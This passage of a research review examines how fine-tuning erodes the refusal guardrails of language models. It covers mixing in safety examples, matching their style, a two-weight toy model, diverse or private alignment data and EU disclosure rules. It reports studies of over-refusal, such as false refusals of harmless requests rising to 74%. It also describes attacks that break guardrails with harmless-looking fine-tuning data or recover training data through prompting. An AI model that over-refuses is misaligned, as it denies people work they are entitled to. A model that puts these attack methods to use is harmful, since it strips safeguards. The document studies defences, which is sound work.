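On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the original safety examples barely protected Llama-2-7B even when they made up half of the mix. The rewritten examples usually brought harmful answers below 5% at a mixing rate of 1%. Models trained with the rewritten examples tended to refuse more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous than models trained with other kinds of safety data, but fewer than the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused 78%.

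Eiras and colleagues also put the harmful test requests into the same format as the training data. The rewritten examples therefore resembled both the task data and the test requests, and the experiment can't show which resemblance mattered.

### Matching the style

A style can be as simple as an opening phrase such as "create a list of". In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) compared 2,134 harmful requests with shortened versions that kept only the harmful subject. They tested 36 models, and 32 complied more often with the full requests.

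They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples that asked for lists or poems. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests in general, and most of all with those in the same style as the training data. Their defence, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples in the matching style to 10,000 task examples. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate during fine-tuning, in percentage points. For the three single-style datasets, the harmful requests had the same style as the task data.

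| Task data | No safety data | Unmatched safety examples | Rewritten with Paraphrase | Style-matched (SafeStyle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 |
| Dolly (mixed styles) | +41.6 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −4.5 |

Matching the style of the safety examples to the task data mattered a lot for poems and legal documents and hardly at all for lists or for Dolly. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-3B trained on legal documents. Its attack success rate rose by 70.5 points without safety data, rose by 44.5 with unmatched safety examples and fell by 6.4 with matched ones. On Dolly, matched examples beat unmatched ones by about a point or less on all three models in the study, probably because the dataset is varied and has no single style to match.

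Paraphrase did about as well as leaving the safety examples unchanged, which seems to conflict with Eiras and colleagues' results. Their manipulated data included a fixed prompt that a rewriting model could easily copy, whereas SafeStyle inserts the phrase that defines the style. Rewriting may help only if it reproduces the feature that the task data share with the harmful requests, but this is a guess that nobody has tested on both datasets.

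### Which requests do mixed-in examples protect?

Some experiments vary the test requests while keeping the safety examples the same. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems and 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. One test set had 400 direct harmful requests, worded much like the safety examples. The other had 100 requests that each began as a maths problem and ended by asking for a post encouraging dangerous behaviour, such as drunk driving.

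Harmful answers to the direct requests rose from 2.75% to 11% after fine-tuning on maths alone, and the safety examples reduced this to 0.25%. For the disguised requests, the rate rose from 4% to 22%, and the safety examples reduced it only to 14%. With two other prompt templates they reduced the rate more, from 41% to 13% and from 38% to 12%, but much of the damage remained. Each figure for the models with safety examples comes from a single run.

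The damage was also concentrated on inputs that resembled the training data. When Lyu and colleagues used Meta's recommended safety prompt in both fine-tuning and testing, the model gave harmful answers to 18.08% of the direct requests. When they used it only in testing, the rate was 1.08%. Including the prompt in fine-tuning made the test inputs look more like the maths examples, and the prompt lost much of its protective effect.

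In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of harm. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 pieces of good advice about sharing and preserving data, for example in research. The models then gave bad advice about private data in 11.9% to 31.2% of cases, up from at most 2.4%. Mixing in as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but examples of good privacy advice did. Before fine-tuning, the models represented the research questions and the privacy questions very similarly. The safety examples that worked were therefore close to the fine-tuning data in subject but called for a different response.

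With these results, the evidence for the three kinds of resemblance looks like this:

| What resembles what | Evidence | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-in examples and original alignment data | Fang and colleagues | Matched the originals on OLMo 2, but answer quality seems to matter more than closeness |
| Mixed-in examples and task data | Eiras and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues | Large benefit if the task has a narrow or manipulated format, small benefit on varied data |
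| Original alignment data and task data | Hsiung and colleagues | Worse in nearly every comparison, usually by a few points |

### Why timing could reverse the effect

A natural explanation for these findings is that safety examples keep correcting the model only while they are in the fine-tuning mix. If training on the task starts to weaken a mixed-in refusal, the loss on that refusal rises and its gradient strengthens the refusal again. A refusal learned at an earlier stage has no term in the loss, so nothing corrects the model when task training overwrites it.

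A made-up model with two weights shows that this can reverse the effect of similarity. One weight responds to harmful content and the other to the task's format, such as a request for a poem. The output is the sum of the weights for the features present in a request. A positive output means refusing and a negative one means answering. The three kinds of training example are:

- a task example, which has the format but no harmful content, with a target of −1
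- a plain safety example, which has harmful content but not the format, with a target of +1
- a matched safety example, which has both, with a target of +1

Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent runs at each stage until the model fits that stage's examples exactly. The table gives the final outputs for two kinds of harmful request.

| Safety example | When the model trains on it | Output, plain harmful request | Output, harmful request in the task's format |
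|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Before the task | 1 | 0 |
| Matched | Before the task | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plain | Together with the task | 1 | 0 |
| Matched | Together with the task | 2 | 1 |

Training on the matched example first sets both weights to 0.5. Fine-tuning on the task then lowers the format weight to −1, so a harmful request in the task's format scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the model answers it. If the matched example stays in the mix during fine-tuning, the model has to fit both examples, which requires weights of 2 and −1. The same request then scores 2 − 1 = +1, and the model refuses it. The matched example is therefore the better choice when trained alongside the task, but the worse choice when trained only beforehand.

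The plain example gives the same result at both times because the task never disturbs it. Once the model has learned the example, its loss stays at zero, so it has no further effect on training. This would explain why Llama 3 gained so little from self-written examples that it already answered safely. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is also consistent with this. Its method repeatedly picks the safety examples that the model is forgetting and that conflict most with the task, along with task examples compatible with them. On models with 1 to 8 billion weights, it beat the strongest competing defence by at least 5.1 points on the paper's average safety score.

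Safety examples from before fine-tuning don't contribute to the gradient during fine-tuning, but they still have an effect because they determine the starting weights. The guardrails that Hsiung and colleagues built still gave Llama-2-7B some protection after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Safety examples can also help after fine-tuning, as Guo and colleagues showed by restoring refusals with ten examples. The important thing may be that the model doesn't train on the task for long without any safety examples.

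### Has anyone compared the two orders?

No published study appears to have compared training on the same safety examples before fine-tuning with mixing them into the fine-tuning data, while also varying how closely they resemble the task data. The closest test is the OLMo 2 experiment in the GR-SAP study. OLMo 2 had already been trained on its original alignment data, and Fang and colleagues compared fine-tuning it with and without those data mixed in again. Mixing them in lowered the share of unsafe responses on all five tasks, from 0.95% to 0.60% on average.

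This agrees with the idea of a continuing pull, but the second group of models saw the safety examples more often as well as later, so repetition could explain the gain. The rates were also so low that there was little damage to prevent. Fang and colleagues did not measure how closely the alignment data resembled each task, so the experiment can't show whether timing changes the effect of that resemblance.

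Hsiung and colleagues varied the refusal examples used before fine-tuning. In their runs with a defence, they also added safety examples during fine-tuning, but they did not vary how closely those examples resembled the task data.

The studies also mean different things by resemblance. Hsiung and colleagues compared hidden states at the end of an answer, while Eiras and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues changed the format or style of the text. A safety example rewritten as a poem might not count as High-Sim for a poetry task under the cosine measure, because the hidden state also depends on what the answer says. A direct test could train four groups of models, one for each row of the two-weight table, using the same set of High-Sim and Low-Sim refusals throughout.

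## Should alignment data be made more diverse or kept private?

If overlap weakens guardrails, developers could make the refusals in their safety-alignment data more varied before anyone fine-tunes the model, so that no task closely resembles all of them. They could also keep the data secret so that nobody can imitate it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could choose, for each customer, the model whose refusals least resemble that customer's data. Hsiung and colleagues recommend secrecy and model choice but tested neither. More experiments are relevant to variety, but few measure how long a guardrail lasts.

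### Variety as a hedge against unknown tasks

Hsiung and colleagues did not compare varied refusals with uniform ones. A Low-Sim subset is the part of a collection farthest from one particular task, and it may be quite uniform itself. They aim for guardrails "tailored to specific downstream tasks", which could suit a company that knows the task in advance and is willing to build a guardrail for it. But the developer of a general chat model can't know what thousands of customers will upload, and refusals far from one task may be close to another.

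Suppose two tasks have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every refusal has the vector (1, 0). The refusals have a cosine similarity of 1 with the first task and 0 with the second, so they are an ideal Low-Sim set for the second task. If half of the refusals had the vector (0, 1) instead, the average cosine similarity would be 0.5 for both tasks.

In general, variety limits the average overlap with every task at once. If all vectors have length 1, then

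average cosine between refusals and task ≤ √a

where a is the average cosine between pairs of refusals. This holds because the left-hand side is the dot product of the two datasets' mean vectors, and the mean of widely scattered vectors is short. If a is 0.64, the average overlap with any task is at most 0.8. If a is 0.16, it is at most 0.4. For someone who accepts the overlap hypothesis, this is a good reason to want variety, since the limit also covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

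But the limit applies only to the average, so a varied set can still include many refusals that closely resemble a task. The experimental evidence for variety is also mixed. Guardrails trained on random refusals, which should be fairly varied, usually lasted less well than those trained on Low-Sim refusals, but adding the most similar refusals to a Low-Sim set made the Llama guardrails safer. A developer who wants variety should therefore probably add new kinds of refusals and keep the old ones.

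### Balancing the types of harm

The most direct test of variety in harm types comes from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, in which Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with a few safety examples. They drew the safety examples from the 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues had published. A language model first labelled each example with one or more types of harm. The researchers then compared several ways of choosing which examples to add:

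- **Random:** any examples.
- **Balanced:** equal numbers from each type of harm.
- **Balanced refusals:** the same, but using only refusals of harmful requests. The pool also contains other kinds of safe answer.
- **Typical:** the examples closest to the average of each type, which cover every type but are similar to one another within it.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to requests from SALAD-Bench that include a jailbreak attempt.

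| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced | Balanced refusals | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 28.6 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 | 23.9 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 350 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

Pham and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that variety across harm types is "crucial" for safety on unseen requests. Balancing helped at six of the seven dataset sizes, but by only 1.3 points on average, and the confidence intervals for random and balanced examples overlap at every size. The largest gain from balancing was 4 points, with 150 examples. Adding 100 more random examples at that size lowered the rate by 13 points.

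The results for typical examples suggest that variety within each type of harm starts to matter as the set grows. With 100 examples, typical ones did about 10 points better than random ones, but with 250 or more they did slightly worse. The figures for typical examples have no confidence intervals, so this pattern could be partly noise.

These experiments also differ from the situation the overlap hypothesis describes. Pham and colleagues added the safety examples during fine-tuning, whereas the hypothesis concerns refusals the model learned before fine-tuning. They also call their model Llama 2 7B, not Llama-2-7B-Chat. If it was the base model, it had no guardrail to lose, and the experiment measured how quickly a few safety examples can build one.

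The number of refusal examples in alignment data has a clearer effect than their variety. In *LoX* (2025), a study of how safety training survives in a model's weights, a model aligned on 22,500 examples gave unsafe answers to 33% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, compared with 15% for a model aligned on 65,600. A larger set often covers more kinds of request, so some of this improvement might come from variety.

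### Narrow refusals that spread too far

Training on a single topic can make a model refuse much more widely. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests using only political examples. In the strongest configuration, unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the same model had largely learned to refuse anything sensitive, and its false refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%.

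The researchers reduced this problem by training on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Wrong refusals on held-out pairs fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. Counting harm types would miss this kind of variety, because the new examples teach the model to tell requests it should refuse from similar ones it should answer.

These results describe models right after refusal training, so they can't show how durable the guardrails were. However, a model that wrongly refuses many harmless requests has to unlearn those refusals when a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data, and that could plausibly weaken its correct refusals too. Comparing guardrails trained with and without the paired requests, before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, would test this.

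Automatic methods can also narrow a dataset without the developer noticing. Developers often have a model write a refusal for each harmful request and drop the requests where it fails. In *Safety for Whom?*, this would have discarded 8,009 requests, or 19.88% of the pool. These were the hard cases, which Fang and colleagues had found provided most of the safety benefit on Llama 3. Further attempts at writing refusals left only 79 requests without one.

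### Wording and language

The best evidence on wording is the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Models that learned to explain their refusals were safer after fine-tuning than models with stock refusals, partly because they were safer before it. Varied wording is probably worthwhile, even if it doesn't slow the loss of safety during fine-tuning.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that aligning a model only in English does not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same types of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Requiring a model to answer in the language of the request usually improved its answers, but it made the smaller, 8-billion-weight Llama model less safe.

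Fine-tuning can widen such gaps. Hawkins and colleagues translated their harmless training data into several languages and found that some models kept refusing harmful requests when both training and testing were in English, but complied much more often when either was in another language. The models' general abilities were a poor predictor of this change. A company could therefore test a fine-tuned model in English, find it safe, and release it even though it answers harmful requests in another language.

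This finding is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the overlap hypothesis. If developers wrote most of their refusals in English, English task data should resemble the refusals more and do more damage, but in some of these models it did less. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because nobody outside the developers knows which languages the refusals were in, and a model can represent the same sentence in two languages almost identically. Hawkins and colleagues also varied only the task data. To test the effect of more diverse alignment data, researchers would train one guardrail in English and another of the same size in several languages, then fine-tune both on the same tasks.

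Developers have good reasons to include more types of harm, more languages and more ways of refusing in alignment data, since a guardrail can't protect against harmful requests it doesn't detect. They have much less evidence that this variety slows the erosion of guardrails during fine-tuning. With a limited budget, collecting more refusals and checking their quality seems safer than adding variety.

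### Choosing the least similar model

Hsiung and colleagues propose a procedure for companies that offer fine-tuning:

1. The customer uploads a dataset.
2. The provider measures how similar the dataset is to the safety-alignment data of each model it could fine-tune.
3. It flags the models with high similarity as risky.
4. It fine-tunes the model with the lowest similarity.

In the paper's diagram, the provider picks one of five candidates, and the resulting model does its task better and keeps its guardrail. Hsiung and colleagues did not run this procedure. They name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that could use it, but don't report that either does.

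Their results show how the procedure could go wrong. If a provider chose among the guardrails they built on each base model, it would pick the model aligned on the 1,000 least similar refusals for any task, because that model has the lowest average similarity by construction. On both Llama models, the chosen model gave more unsafe answers for every task than the model aligned on all 7,774 refusals, by 7 to 18 percentage points on Llama-2-7B and 3 to 24 points on Llama-2-13B. On the two Gemma models, it would have been the better choice in five of eight cases.

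A careful provider would avoid some of these mistakes by first discarding candidates with weak guardrails, since the models with only 1,000 refusals were already much less safe before fine-tuning. But if the provider also has to consider the size and strength of each guardrail, the similarity score is useful at most for choosing between candidates that are otherwise equal.

Real candidate models also differ in much more than their refusals. Hsiung and colleagues gave each of their base models the same 7,774 refusals and then fine-tuned them all on Alpaca. Llama-2-7B ended with 32% unsafe answers, Llama-2-13B with 38%, Gemma-2-9B with 63% and Gemma-2-2B with 66%. The choice of base model changed the result by up to 33 points, while the typical gap between High-Sim and Low-Sim refusals was about 5. Raw cosine scores from different models also aren't comparable, because some models give high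 cosines even to unrelated texts. A provider could compute all the vectors with one reference model, but nobody has checked whether those scores would predict damage in the other models.

The procedure also requires access to each candidate model's safety-alignment data. OpenAI and Anthropic have these data for their own models, but a company that hosts other developers' open-weight models usually doesn't, because developers rarely publish such data, as Fang and colleagues note. The hosting company could try comparing the customer's data with substitute data generated by each model, but it wouldn't know how well the substitutes approximate the original data.

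A simpler method is to fine-tune the leading candidates and test them, which takes only minutes with a small dataset. Providers should test the finished model anyway, since no similarity score can show whether it still refuses harmful requests. Scoring would be useful mainly when the customer's dataset is so large that training several candidates is too expensive. It could also help a provider decide how many safety examples to mix in, where an inaccurate score would matter less.

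### The argument for keeping the data private

Hsiung and colleagues call keeping alignment data confidential "a crucial preventative measure". They reason that fine-tuning weakens a guardrail faster when the task data resembles the alignment data, so someone who has seen the alignment data could assemble a similar, harmless-looking dataset and use it to dismantle the guardrail.

The threat is most plausible for a closed model with a fine-tuning service. The provider can screen uploads for harmful content, so an attacker needs examples that look harmless, and knowing the alignment data might help them find some. Keeping the data private would do little to protect an open-weight model, because an attacker can train it directly on harmful examples without any screening.

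However, the experiments do not test this threat. Hsiung and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed the refusals, while an attacker changes the task data after the guardrail has been trained, so the result may not carry over. The right experiment would compare two attackers who choose the same number of harmless examples for the same model, one with access to its refusals and one without. If both did the same damage, publishing the refusals would not have helped the attacker.

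Existing results for attackers without access to the alignment data are discouraging for anyone relying on secrecy. In a pilot, Hsiung and colleagues broke the guardrail of Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmless examples picked without any knowledge of Meta's refusals. Guo and colleagues caused a similar collapse with 100 random examples and full fine-tuning. LoRA did much less damage, so a provider can reduce this risk by controlling the training recipe, whatever the attacker knows.

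An attacker with access to the alignment data might still do better, but not by much where attackers without it already cause near-total collapse. Knowing the refusals would matter most where fine-tuning on random harmless data does little damage, as with LoRA or a well-defended service, and nobody has tested it there.

It is also unclear whether an attacker could weaken the guardrail by imitating the safety-alignment data. A close copy would consist of refusals, and training on it would strengthen the guardrail. The gradient rankings of He and colleagues suggest that the danger comes from data that resemble the alignment data but call for a different response. If so, an attacker would need more than similarity to the refusals. The case for secrecy is therefore a reasonable conjecture, but the paper states it more confidently than its evidence allows.

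### How much stays secret?

Withholding a dataset does not keep all of it private, because models can repeat what they learned from it. Barbero and colleagues studied this in open models whose training data are public, so they could check the outputs against the originals. They mainly studied OLMo 2, which had been instruction-tuned on about 939,000 question-and-answer pairs. They used a simple prompting method to generate a million samples from the 13-billion-weight version, then searched the training set for the closest match to each.

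Many samples were near-copies of training examples. The paper plots the best match for each training example instead of giving a single share recovered, and it notes that the model had memorised some examples much more than others. The number of near-copies found also depends on the measure, since string matching misses most of those that text embeddings detect.

In a smaller sample of 1,000 outputs, the average best match had an embedding score of 0.892, below the 0.95 cut-off for a memorised example, so a typical output resembled something in the training set without being a near-copy. That distinction matters a great deal for copyright or personal data, but it may not for overlap between alignment and fine-tuning data, since an attacker who wants similar data doesn't need exact copies.

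To test whether the recovered data were useful, Barbero and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 generated examples and compared it with one trained on the original data. The two scored similarly on most tests, including general knowledge (MMLU), where the model trained on generated data scored 60.5% against 61.2%. It did better on school maths (78.5% against 73.8%) but much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

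None of the eight benchmarks measured refusals. Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" to mean any data that steers a model's behaviour, including maths and long-document tasks, so their results do not show how much of a model's safety data an outsider could recover. They found that models were more likely to memorise examples that came in many versions. Stock refusals fit that description, so they are likely candidates for recovery, but this is a guess.

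The method also requires control over how the model's input is formatted, which users of closed models normally lack. The researchers say that the attack does not immediately apply to such models, though earlier work suggests that a version of it might. Companies with closed models can therefore keep their data more private than companies that release weights, and the privacy argument concerns the fine-tuning services of these closed-model companies.

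Even so, an easier way to learn how a closed model refuses is to send it harmful requests and read the answers. Hsiung and colleagues built their own guardrails from Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to such requests. Providers can hide which requests they trained on, but not the refusals their models give to anyone who asks. Much of the raw material for alignment data is public anyway, including BeaverTails, Anthropic's collection of provocative questions and the full training set of OLMo 2.

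### What secrecy costs

Secrecy has already limited research on this question. Hsiung and colleagues had to build their own guardrails, which may not behave like commercial ones. Barbero and colleagues, like Fang and colleagues, could check their results against the original data only for models whose developers had published that data.

The same restriction affects companies that want to fine-tune models safely. They can mix the original refusals into their own data, or check how similar their data are to those refusals, only if the developer shares them. Two of the recommendations by Hsiung and colleagues therefore conflict. Choosing a model by how similar its alignment data are to the fine-tuning data requires access to the alignment data, so if those data are private, only the developer can make that choice.

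European law requires some disclosure, but much less than an overlap study would need. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, and this applies to open-source models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. What a provider has to reveal about its refusals depends on where they came from:

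| Source of the refusals | What the template asks for |
|---|---|
| Large public dataset | Its name and a link |
| Smaller public dataset | A general description of the content |
| Private dataset from a third party | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Written by an AI model | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about the model |
| Written or labelled by people for the provider | A description in the provider's own words |

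A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind, such as text, that the provider used. Safety data will almost never reach that share. OLMo 2's whole instruction-tuning set has about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 5 gigabytes of text, while its pre-training mix is 22.4 terabytes. In a mix that size, the instruction-tuning set would have to be more than a hundred times bigger before the provider had to name it, and refusals are only a small part of such a set.

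The European Commission left this gap on purpose. According to the notice, the template protects trade secrets, including exactly how providers curate data and train their models, and it doesn't require the exact mix of sources. Providers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The notice lists research into a model's limitations and risks among the benefits of transparency, and providers may volunteer more detail. But a researcher could not use the required summary to sort a model's refusals by similarity, and an attacker would learn little from it.

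Few companies had complied by the start of 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found five published summaries by 12 January, none from a major provider. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

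Developers who don't want to release their refusals could still make the overlap hypothesis testable by publishing similarity scores between their safety-alignment data and a fixed list of public datasets, such as Alpaca, Dolly and SAMSum, along with the number of refusals and the types of harm they cover. Outside researchers could then fine-tune the models on those datasets and see whether the scores predict the damage to the guardrails. An attacker would gain far less from a handful of scores than from the refusals themselves. Unless such tests show that access to the refusals makes attacks substantially more damaging, the known harm of secrecy to research and defence outweighs its unmeasured benefit.
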